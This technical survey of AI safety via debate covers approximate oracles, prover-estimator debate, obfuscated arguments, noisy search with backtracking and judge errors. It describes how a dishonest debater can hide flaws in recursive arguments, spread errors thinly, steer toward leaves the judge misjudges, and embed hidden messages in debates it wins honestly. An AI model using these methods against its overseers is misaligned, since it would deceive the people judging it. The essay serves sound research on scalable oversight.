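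These debaters partly share interests, because each benefits when the other rules out a falsehood. Their payoffs are positively correlated at every setting where the study could measure the correlation. There is no judge, and a debater who leaves gives up only the chance to learn more. A recursive debate, by contrast, is zero-sum, and an agent that stops arguing loses. Neither side would settle for a stalemate, even if it improved accuracy, so the designers would have to write a depth limit into the rules. The error rates aren't directly comparable either, because invalid arguments in the model are chosen at random, whereas a dishonest debater would look for the one its opponent was most likely to accept.

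### Can debaters work from an approximate picture of human judgment?

The proofs for recursive debate allow the honest debater little error, and theorists have asked whether they could allow more. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the debaters consult the same oracle as the judge, which in effect assumes that the debaters can predict human answers perfectly. They acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems, and they ask whether an "approximately correct oracle" would be enough.

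The same paper partly addresses the case where the debaters are slightly wrong about every question, because it includes a protocol for human answers that vary by chance. For example, Alice might predict that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study of caffeine and learning. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her prediction. The protocol works for computations in which a small shift in all the human probabilities changes the final probability by at most *K* times as much.

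But the permitted error is tiny. The judge rules against Alice if her figure differs from the raters' by 1/(600*K*) or more, which is about 0.17 percentage points when *K* is 1. To measure such a small difference, the judge collects about 20 million answers. These constants suit a proof, and a practical version would presumably be less strict. A more basic limitation is that *K* can grow in proportion to the length of the computation, which shrinks the permitted error by the same factor.

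Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that if Alice shifts all her probabilities in the same direction by less than 1/(2,400*K*), and both sides take enough samples, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. This supports the idea that debaters can work with a slightly biased picture of human judgment. However, they present the result as a danger, because a debater could use the same freedom to put hidden information into a debate that it wins honestly.

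One proposal lets Bob challenge the average of Alice's deviations over many rounds. An Alice without a persistent bias would still win at least 60% of debates about true claims, while an Alice with a persistent bias above a certain size would win less than 1%. Once the average covers more than 256 rounds, this check catches some biases that the original protocol tolerates. But it can't distinguish a manipulative Alice from an honest one who slightly overestimates how often people say yes. Protection against hidden messages may therefore require more accurate debaters, at least in this protocol.

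None of this helps if the debaters' understanding is badly wrong on a few questions. A hostile Bob who knows of one such question can object there and win. If Bob shares Alice's misconception, he doesn't object, and the mistake enters the result without any human seeing it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's work but still assumes that the honest side can always force the right outcome. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a logical circuit, Bob points to a gate, and the judge checks it. For a circuit with 2<sup>20</sup> gates, the judge reads only 23 bits, but Alice must write more than a million values without a mistake. If her errors were independent, she would need an error rate of about one in ten million per value to succeed 90% of the time.

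Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and they replace the debate with a single prover. Their method works if the output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, which lets the checker test only a sample of the answers. They consider this requirement natural because human judgment is error-prone anyway, and suggest meeting it by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. The result doesn't settle the question about approximate oracles, because the checker compares each sampled answer with the real oracle, and an honest prover with a wrong answer in the sample would still fail.

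### Can theorists relax the prover's accuracy?

Another open problem on AISI's list is whether a proof for the prover-estimator protocol could work with a less accurate prover. To win with the truth, Alice, the prover, has to find the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from the right answer and say whether it is too high or too low. If her own estimates are poor, she may pursue a subclaim on which Bob is right, or name the wrong direction and lose reward. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so a mistake near the leaves loses the most reward.

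The question appears to be open. The corrected July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper and the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues both still require an honest Alice to have correct answers throughout the tree.

AISI suggests two ideas that might help. The first is to treat accidental and intentional mistakes differently. AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less damage because nobody has placed them where they matter most, and it asks for a proof that arguments can be less stable if the debate only has to avoid intentional mistakes. The second is to aim for honesty, which is a weaker property than correctness. The existing theorems give no guarantee for questions that nobody can answer perfectly. A theorem about honesty might show that the debate at least returns the system's best guess on such questions, but researchers would first have to agree on a formal definition of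 honesty, and AISI offers only an initial proposal.

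## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

The calculations so far assume that an honest Bob usually recognises a false subclaim, but in some debates he can't. He may know that Alice's claim is false, and therefore that at least one of her subclaims is false, but still have to guess which one. If one subclaim in *q* is false at each level, his error rate is 1 − 1/*q* and his chance of reaching the flaw is 1/*q*<sup>*d*</sup>, which is about one in a million for a tree the size of the halved computation.

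In the halved computation, Bob can find the flaw by running the program and comparing its states with Alice's reports. Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, which leave him nothing to compare. A few flawed steps make such an argument invalid, but it is too large for random checks to find them, and neither debater knows where they are. Alice's ignorance matters because if she knew where the flaw was, a Bob who was a copy of her could probably work it out too.

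### A composite number with unknown factors

The standard example, from cryptography, is factoring large numbers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A primality test such as Miller–Rabin quickly shows that it is composite but doesn't produce a factor, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for factoring such numbers on an ordinary computer.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she splits these candidates into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. She sets the boundary so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side. Bob has run a primality test and knows that one of the two claims is false. But if he could reliably tell which one, at this level and every level below, about 1,000 choices would lead him to the factor and he would have broken the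 code. If he guesses, his chance of reaching the factor is less than one in 10<sup>300</sup>. Alice needs no special knowledge, since she only has to divide a range and deny that it contains a factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same strategy with *q* ranges at each level and work out how it affects training. If Bob picks at random, honest and dishonest play differ in expected reward by only 1/*q*<sup>*d*</sup>, so Bob needs about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates on average to catch one flaw.

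An honest Alice can face a similar debate. She claims that RSA-2048 is composite, cites the test, and proves the test correct in two steps. The first is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is never wrong about composites. A dishonest Bob replies, as the honest Bob did about the two ranges, that one of the steps must be false but he can't say which. If the judge follows either argument down to a single step, that step will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

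Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. A mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. The proof is therefore probably sound if nobody can find a mistake in it, but Bob's failure to name a factor hardly suggests that the number is prime. An honest debater might be able to explain this to the judge. Barnes and Christiano worry about arguments for which the debater can't explain why failing to find a flaw is weak evidence, either because it isn't clear how hard a flaw would be to find or because the debater is relying only on an intuition from many similar cases.

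*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to expose Alice if she is bluffing. He multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in some range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, the debate continues on that question and Bob wins. The planted questions must look exactly like the real ones, since otherwise Alice could admit ignorance on the planted questions and bluff on the rest. Bob can make such questions for factoring. But for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, it is hard to produce even one question with a known answer, so the method can't work in general.

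### The physics debates

The problem came up in experiments with people before anyone had a protocol to address it. Barnes and colleagues had two people who understood a physics question argue for different answers, one of them honestly, before a judge who knew much less physics. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. In early free-text debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable.

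New rules solved several early problems, such as evasive answers, but not the problem of arguments too large or confusing for either debater to understand. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't point to the mistake. The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other, which recursion was supposed to make unnecessary.

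By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could write obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published trees for three of them, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Near the top of each tree, an honest opponent can't tell which branch leads to the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by checking every node. Other researchers, including Irving, had pointed out years earlier that optimal play can be computationally intractable. The new observation was that a dishonest person could often create this problem in an ordinary-language debate, with arguments that looked much like honest ones.

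A judge has trouble telling honest trees from dishonest ones because the judge sees only one leaf, where the two sides almost agree. In the partial honest trees drawn for comparison, with about 30 nodes each, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. Such small doubts matter when a conclusion depends on many claims. If Bob gives each of 30 independent claims a 96% chance of being true, he gives all 30 together only a 29% chance.

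They scored such answers with a rule that rewards debaters for stating accurate probabilities. Under a logarithmic score, a standard rule of this kind, an honest answer of 99.9% beats a dishonest 96% only if the judge is at least 98.9% confident that the claim is true. This calculation fits their finding that the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident. A judge who was 95% sure of a true statement about buoyancy would side with the dishonest debater.

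The evidence from these debates is suggestive at best. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written several such arguments and concluded from reviewing them that a practiced debater could probably produce them in general. Barnes could sometimes sense that an argument in mechanics was suspicious, for instance because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. She would not have had that sense in quantum physics, and a lay judge may not have it in either field.

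### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments. Alice starts with the answer she has to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that assuming it helps her case if it is false. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, and she defends both claims the same way. After many rounds, either she is defending something true, or she has collected so many false assumptions that the rest of the argument is easy to make.

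A version in formal logic shows why Bob can't tell where to look. Let *F* be the false claim, and let *A* be a statement that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true. Alice makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one of them is false and Bob has an even chance of picking it. To defend the first claim, Alice picks another statement *B* that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "if *B*, then *A*" and "if that implication holds, then *A*". She defends the second claim the same way, with a new statement *C*. Exactly one of the four new claims is false, and each is equally likely to be that one.

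Every further level doubles the number of claims and halves the chance that any given one is false. After five levels there are 32 claims, and an honest Bob can only say that each is about 97% likely to be true. That 3% doubt is about as large as the largest leaf disagreement in the physics trees. After 20 levels, he has to say that each claim is almost certainly true, although he knows that one is false. In a real subject, Alice also has to find relevant, plausible statements that neither debater is sure of, and it is less clear that she always can.

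### Small arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, we can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw. Random checking can do this if the argument is small enough for us to check most of it, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only when many steps are wrong.

A judge needs to check far fewer leaves when an argument is robust to small errors. If one false leaf among a million can overturn the conclusion, the judge has to check 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least a tenth of the leaves are false, 29 random checks are enough to have a 95% chance of finding a false leaf when the conclusion is wrong.

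Alice can also hide a fairly large error by spreading it thinly. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate over long ones. Suppose Alice overstates a total by 1,000. She splits the excess evenly between her estimates for the two halves of the range, and does the same at every level. If her estimates are otherwise accurate, the excess in any one range is about one after ten levels, and after 20 levels nearly all ranges have correct counts. Each random choice by Bob excludes about half of the remaining errors, so he probably finds none if the debate has many more levels than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

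Random checking also removes much of the reason for holding a debate. With enough computing power to check most of the steps, both debaters can write out their full arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge can read every step. Barnes and Christiano still thought debate might verify arguments too large for an unaided person, provided those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. In complexity theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time would reach only the class MA instead of PSPACE. MA contains the problems for which a randomized polynomial-time checker can verify a written proof.

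They believed that many important decisions lie outside this limit. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They rely on concepts and instincts formed by experience, and the argument they would have to give in a debate may differ so much from their usual reasoning that those instincts no longer help them find a mistake in it. Li and colleagues have since proved that no recursive debate of the kind they study can efficiently settle less robust arguments if the protocol can use human judgment only by querying it.

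### Does prover-estimator debate solve the problem?

Prover-estimator debate was designed for this situation. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, so he can express doubt about all of them without finding the false one. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes commented there that she was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the title of the full paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change. The corrected version of July 2026 still has that title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

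Irving replied, "I agree with this!" He hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because he thought later experiments had been underpowered to detect the problem.

Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked why Barnes was not more persuaded, and suggested that she might already have seen obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, the guarantee for an honest Alice. Barnes answered that this had always been her view, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated can keep out lies, but it is hard to keep them out without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same.

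Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede this point. Their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when the conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, so it rejects both. If Alice's only argument is a long chain of physics claims that must all be right, she would lose on average even if she were honest and knew the answer. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters could supply proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This might work for the proof of the primality test, but not for the argument about icebergs.

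Much therefore depends on how often honest debaters can find a sturdier argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but they leave open whether most questions have such evidence and whether a human judge could tell that it was independent. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. She also thought obfuscated arguments might be hard to construct for arbitrary claims.

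She also hoped for a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there was one. They would be able to find any flaw in the proof of the primality test, because they have mathematical concepts that let them quickly judge a proposed lemma, but they have nothing comparable for judging the ranges of possible factors. Such a protocol could accept some large and fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

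Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and they argue about whether it uses one theorem to prove another. The dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau noted that it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

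## Can a debate recover from a wrong turn?

Even when Bob can usually tell which half of a computation is faulty, one mistake can lose him the debate, because switching branches counts as conceding. If the rules let him go back up the tree, the same mistake might add only a few rounds. Finding the flaw would then be a search in which some of the answers are wrong, a problem mathematicians have studied since the 1960s.

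In 1961 Alfréd Rényi described a version of twenty questions in which some answers may be lies. Stanisław Ulam later rediscovered it and asked how many questions it takes to find one of a million objects if one answer may be a lie. Finding one of the 1,048,576 steps of the halved computation takes 20 yes-no questions if every answer is true. Asking each question twice, and a third time if the answers disagree, protects against one lie but takes up to 41 questions. A standard error-correcting code needs only 25, the fewest possible. With 24 questions, each step would need 25 series of answers to itself, one without a lie and one for each place the lie could fall, but the 2<sup>24</sup> possible series allow only 16 per step.

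Noisy binary search drops the limit on the number of lies. Each answer is wrong with a fixed probability, independently of the others, like each of Bob's choices in the simple model.

### A search that can step back

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, described a search that can undo its own mistakes. The task is to find where a number X belongs in a sorted list. Each node of a binary tree stands for an interval, from the whole range at the root to the gap between two neighbouring entries at a leaf. The search starts at the root and repeats these steps:

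1. Compare X with both ends of the current interval, to test whether X still lies inside it.
2. If either comparison puts X outside, go up to the parent node.
3. If both put X inside, compare X with the middle of the interval and go down to the half where X seems to lie.
4. After a fixed number of moves, stop and return the current interval.

A test can fail because of an earlier mistake or a mistake in the test itself. The algorithm moves back up the tree in either case, because an unnecessary return does little harm. Each leaf has a chain of copies of itself below it. A search that reaches the right leaf early keeps testing it and moving down the chain, so a few later errors can't move the search away from that leaf.

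In the halved computation, Bob can test whether a stretch starts in a true state and ends in a false one by comparing both ends with his own run of the program. He can then compare the midpoint to choose a half. If he has taken a wrong turn, the test should fail, and he can go back. Alice doesn't have to commit to the fault's location in advance, because every false stretch has a false half. But she must not change any report she has already made, or she could move the fault to a place Bob has just left.

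The proof treats the search as a random walk. Let β be the chance that a move is wrong. A correct move brings Bob one step closer to the faulty leaf, and a wrong move takes him at most one step further away. On average he gains at least 1 − 2β steps per move, so a tree of depth *d* takes about *d*/(1 − 2β) moves. Feige and colleagues repeat each comparison a few times to reduce β to one third, which gives about 3*d* moves. In 6*d* moves, Bob's expected gain is 2*d*. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random steps, his chance of gaining less than *d* is at most *e*<sup>−*d*/12</sup>. This is about 0.02% at depth 100 and shrinks as the tree gets deeper.

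The alternative is to repeat each query until the majority answer is reliable, and never go back. All *d* choices must then be right. To keep the total chance of failure below *Q*, each choice can fail with probability at most about *Q*/*d*. A majority's error rate falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, so each query needs on the order of log(*d*/*Q*) of them. The total is *d* log(*d*/*Q*), whereas backtracking needs only a constant times *d* for a fixed *Q*. Feige and colleagues also proved that some problems can't avoid the extra logarithmic factor. One is deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, where a single misread bit reverses the answer.

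### The halved computation with 5% errors

Suppose each of Bob's moves has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Without backtracking, he needs 20 correct moves in a row and reaches the faulty step 36% of the time. With backtracking, he needs 20 more correct moves than wrong ones, so two extra moves make up for each mistake. This simple model gives the following chances.

| Moves allowed | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
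|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the faulty step | 36% | 70% | 88% | 96% | 99% | 99.7% |

The table understates the work backtracking takes, because a move in the 1994 algorithm can take three checks, while a plain halving step takes one. If each check has a 5% error rate, all three are right only 86% of the time. Bob then needs 40 moves, or up to 120 checks, for a 98% chance of reaching the fault. He could get the same chance with 100 checks and no backtracking by making each check five times and following the majority. At 20 levels, the logarithmic factor is too small to matter. But at 1,000 levels, repetition needs 11,000 checks to succeed more than 99% of the time, while backtracking needs about 4,500.

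### How few checks could be enough?

Later work reduced the constants. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, studied a harder version in which some comparisons are less reliable than others and the searcher doesn't know which. They gave two algorithms that avoid the logarithmic factor, one that backtracks and one that keeps a weight for every possible position. Ben-Or and Hassidim (2008), in *The Bayesian Learner is Optimal for Noisy Binary Search*, objected that backtracking leads to large constants, and also used weights.

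With such a method, Bob would give each of the million steps a weight for how likely it is to be the faulty one. He would check the state that divides the total weight most evenly, then raise the weights on the side the answer favours and lower the others. A wrong answer shifts the weights the wrong way, but later answers can shift them back.

Information theory sets the minimum. Identifying one of *n* steps takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, and an answer with error probability *p* supplies at most

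*I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits. At 5% this is 0.71 bits, so 20 bits take about 28 checks. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved upper and lower bounds that match, up to lower-order terms, for any fixed error rate. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, found two serious gaps in the proofs of Ben-Or and Hassidim and gave a simple method of their own. If the fault is equally likely to be anywhere, it takes on average at most (log<sub>2</sub> *n* + log<sub>2</sub>(1/*Q*) + 3)/*I*(*p*) checks, where *Q* is again the permitted chance of failure. For a 98% chance of finding the fault in the halved computation, this comes to about 40.

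These methods jump from one part of the computation to another, so Bob could use them only if Alice had to report any state he asked about. Backtracking fits a recursive debate better because it moves only between a claim and its subclaims.

### Two speakers on a noisy line

In a debate, unlike a search with one searcher, each side's statement depends on what the other has just said. The computer scientist Leonard Schulman studied this situation in the early 1990s for two parties talking over a noisy channel. An ordinary error-correcting code protects a long message by encoding it as a whole. *Interactive Communication with Unknown Noise Rate* (2015) explains that such codes fall short in a conversation, where each bit depends on the bits received so far. The sender can't encode the whole message in advance because the later parts don't exist yet. If one party mishears an early bit, all its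 later replies may be based on that mistake.

Schulman's solution uses a tree code. The sender transmits one symbol for each new bit, but each symbol depends on everything the sender has said so far. If two histories differ at some point, their symbols must differ in at least a fixed fraction of the positions from there on. Suppose the fraction is one half and the listener misheard a bit ten symbols ago. At least five of the ten symbols sent since then differ from those the listener's version of the history would produce. *Noisy Interactive Quantum Communication* (2013) identifies this as the property that makes tree codes useful, since enough correct transmissions later let the listener repair an earlier mistake. The conversation grows only by a constant factor, even if an adversary corrupts one symbol in 240.

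Schulman proved that such codes exist but had no efficient way to build them. *Potent Tree Codes and their applications* (2011) avoided this difficulty by using a weaker kind of code that random construction almost always produces. Dittmer and Ostrovsky (2026), in *Explicit O(1) Tree Code*, finally gave an efficient construction with a fixed set of symbols and a fixed fraction of differences. Peczarski (2004), in *Strategy in Ulam's Game and Tree Code Give Error-Resistant Protocols*, connected the problem to Ulam's by showing that winning strategies in a generalised form of Ulam's game are equivalent to error-resistant protocols.

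In these conversations, both speakers are trying to communicate and errors come only from the channel, whereas in a debate one speaker benefits from the other's mistakes. Tree codes also rely on every new symbol depending on the whole history, but a recursive debate drops most of its history when it moves to a narrower claim.

### Can Bob tell that he has gone wrong?

Backtracking depends on the test at each node. In the halved computation, the test takes little work because Bob has his own run to compare with. He may not need a rule that lets him go back, since he can repeat a check in private before he chooses a half. Such a rule matters more when Alice's statements further down reveal something Bob couldn't have known earlier, such as a short and obviously sound justification for a claim he thought suspicious.

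Bob has no such test for an obfuscated argument, because true and false subclaims look the same to him. Even if he had a test that was right 51% of the time, each answer would give him about 0.0003 bits, and finding one flawed step among a million would take at least 69,000 checks. At 50% he learns nothing, and his walk doesn't tend to move towards the flaw.

A debater who has taken a wrong turn can still test a leaf, since even the judge can do that. But if the leaf is correct, he learns only that he went wrong somewhere above it. If he goes back and tries another leaf each time, he examines about half a million leaves on average in a tree of depth 20.

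To go back, Bob must also be able to reach a different answer when he looks at a state again. Suppose he misjudges 5% of the program's states, the same way every time. After a wrong turn, the stretch he is in has the misjudged state at one end, so he repeats the mistake and the stretch passes his test. He may not notice until the debate has narrowed to the single step next to that state, and that step turns out to be correct.

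Gu and Xu point out that if an algorithm can compare each pair of items only once, it can't reliably sort a whole list without mistakes. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) handles wrong comparisons by comparing an item with several neighbouring entries rather than repeating the same comparison. A successful search then ends at or near the right place. This is good enough for a nearly sorted list, but not for Bob, who loses if he leads the judge to a correct step next to the faulty one.

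Xu (2026) analysed errors between these extremes in *Local Search with Correlated Randomness*. Earlier answers can make a run of wrong answers certain, as long as the whole sequence keeps a minimum amount of randomness. If the randomness exceeds that minimum by a fixed margin, backtracking still takes a number of queries proportional to the depth. At the minimum, Xu's guarantee is only cubic, so doubling the depth may require eight times as many queries. Restarting the search supplies no fresh randomness. A debate between copies of the same model may have a similar problem if the same things confuse the copies each time.

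### Making the critic pay to go back

A right to return also helps a dishonest Bob. If Alice's claim is true, he can follow one branch to a correct leaf, say he made a mistake, and try another. Without a limit on returns, he can repeat this until he finds an error or the judge loses patience.

Barnes and Christiano ran into a version of this problem in their debates between people. Their rules let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent about what a statement meant, which is impossible with human debaters. Instead, a debater who received an unexpected answer could go back to the point where the disputed term first appeared and change both answers and choices of branch. This required some good faith, because a debater could otherwise force the debate back an impractical number of times.

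A limit on the number of moves would contain the damage. With 30 moves in a tree of depth 20, Bob can go up at most five times and still end at a leaf, which is the only one the judge has to decide. An honest Alice then has to report at most 25 midpoints instead of 20. If she misreports 1% of them at random, the chance that Bob finds a mistake rises from 18% to at most 22%. If Bob can predict her mistakes, being able to go up helps him little, because he could have gone straight to one anyway.

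Debaters could also have to give up some of their score to return to an earlier point in the debate. Barnes and Christiano introduced recursion payments to deal with a related abuse, in which a dishonest debater kept asking the same question and choosing to pursue it, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could understand. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If one is willing, that debater chooses, and if both are, a random draw decides between them. A debater who keeps choosing branches this way without reaching a claim that settles the dispute in their favour loses score each time.

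These payments are for going further down, but a debate could also charge for going back up. In the simple model, each return gives a dishonest Bob at most one more report to attack. If Alice misreports 1% of midpoints, a pointless return is unprofitable for him once the charge exceeds 1% of the difference between winning and losing. An honest Bob who gets 5% of his moves wrong needs about 1.1 returns on average to reach the fault. If each return were charged at 2%, he would pay about 2.2% of that difference on average, and the returns would raise his chance of winning from 36% to nearly 100%.

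*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* offers another partial precedent. It describes a debate in which the judge scores every exchange and the scores add up. In its example, when one debater refutes the other's argument, the refuted debater loses two points and the opponent gains one. If the debate is likely enough to continue, a debater with no honest reply does better to concede than to make one up, because the opponent would refute that too. Debaters therefore lose fewer points by admitting a mistake than by defending it, and an honest Bob would need the same to be true.

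However, the penalty would have to suit the error rates, which vary from question to question. If Alice's reports are wrong 10% of the time, a penalty of 2% no longer discourages a dishonest Bob. In a zero-sum debate, Alice also gains whatever Bob loses, so a dishonest Alice has one more reason to split her claims in ways that confuse him.

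## What happens when the human judge makes mistakes?

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right about the leaf where a debate ends. Real judges can err in several ways. A tired judge may misjudge any leaf by chance. People may disagree about a question, so the answer depends on who is asked. Nearly everyone may also be wrong about the same question, in which case asking more people doesn't help.

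### A random error costs the same at any depth

Suppose the judge gets any leaf wrong with probability η, whatever the leaf is about. Let *W* be the chance that the debate ends at a leaf where a correct verdict would favour the honest side. In this simple model, the honest side wins with probability

(1 − η)*W* + η(1 − *W*) = ½ + (1 − 2η)(*W* − ½).

A deeper debate still lowers *W*, but the factor 1 − 2η appears only once because the judge decides only one leaf. An honest Bob with a 1% error rate leads 82% of 20-level debates to a false leaf. If the judge errs 5% of the time, Bob wins 79% of all the debates. A judge with the same error rate who had to approve 20 steps in a row would get them all right only 36% of the time.

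Random errors are also easy to reduce. If three people judge the leaf independently and the majority decides, an error rate of 5% falls to 0.7%. With five people, it falls to 0.1%.

### A liar can choose the leaf

Now suppose the judge always misjudges one particular leaf in a million and is right about all the others. If neither debater knows which leaves these are, a debate ends at one of them about once in a million times, at any depth. But a dishonest Bob who does know can steer towards one, just as he can towards Alice's own mistakes, so he only needs the tree to contain one. If the misjudged leaves are scattered at random, the chance of this is

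1 − (1 − η)<sup>*q*<sup>*d*</sup></sup>.

If each claim splits into two subclaims per level and the judge gets one leaf in a million wrong, the chance that the tree contains at least one misjudged leaf is 0.1% at ten levels and 65% at 20. At 30 levels, the tree has about a billion leaves and almost certainly contains many misjudged ones.

A dishonest Alice has similar power. She decides where to put the false step, and an honest Bob then leads the judge to it. She may have more options than there are leaves, because she can falsify the same step in many ways.

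Training rewards debaters for arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses, so they can find those weaknesses without being told about them. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the lies that fooled the judge were already clustered on 8 and 9.

### When the right answer is a probability

If people disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, there may be no single correct verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this in their paper on doubly-efficient debate, which aims for an honest debater to do about as much work as solving the problem takes, and for the judge to do far less. They model human judgment as a stochastic oracle, which answers "yes" to each question with a probability fixed for that question and draws a new answer each time. If three quarters of people would find a flaw, the right answer is 75%, and a person who finds none hasn't made a mistake.

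The debate is about a computation of *T* steps, each of which writes down one bit, a 0 or a 1. Some steps follow a fixed rule, and others record a human answer. Alice claims that the final bit would be 1 with probability at least two thirds, and if her claim is false, the probability is below one third. The debaters carry out the computation together, repeating the first four of these steps for each bit:

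1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits already written.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
5. If he does, the judge collects many human answers to that one question. Alice loses if the share of "yes" answers is too far from her figure, and wins otherwise.
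6. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice wins if the final bit is 1.

Suppose Alice says that 75% of people would find a flaw, and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. Since 0.43 is below 0.75, the debate continues as if a person had found a flaw.

The joint draw addresses a problem in the 2018 paper: a dishonest Alice could pick the outcomes of chance events to suit herself. The sum of the two sides' numbers is uniformly random as long as one side picks its number at random. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate, so neither side can see the other's number before picking its own.

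### Why tiny errors can change the result

Bob's right to stop the debate protects against a false probability only if the judge can tell it from the true one. But in a long computation, Alice may be able to win with lies that are each too small for the judge to detect.

Suppose a computation asks one person about each clause of a 10,000-clause contract and approves the contract only if nobody objects. If each clause has a 0.02% chance of drawing an objection, the contract passes with probability 0.9998<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 14%. Alice claims it would pass at least two thirds of the time, and says at every clause that the chance of an objection is zero. Each statement is off by only 0.02 percentage points, but if Bob challenges none of them, the contract is certain to pass. In general, errors of order 1/*T* at each of *T* steps can change the final probability by a constant amount.

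Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the protocol to computations that don't magnify small changes too much. Let *O* be the real pattern of human answers and *O*′ any other pattern. A computation *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every input *x*,

|P[*M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*<sup>*O*′</sup>(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · max<sub>*z*</sub> |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|,

where the maximum is over all questions *z*. The final probability thus changes by less than *K* times the largest change in any human probability. For the contract, a change of 0.0002 moves the result by 0.86, so *K* must be more than 4,300.

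Other ways of combining the same answers are much less sensitive. A computation that picks one clause at random and returns one person's opinion of it has a *K* of about 1. A majority vote over all the clauses has a *K* of about 4 if 75% of people would accept each clause, because each probability would have to fall by 25 percentage points to overturn the vote. But if people are almost evenly split on every clause, a small shift can decide the vote, and *K* is about 0.8√*T*, or 80 for the contract. *K* describes sensitivity to changes in human probabilities, roughly as the stability ρ describes sensitivity to changes in the answers to subclaims.

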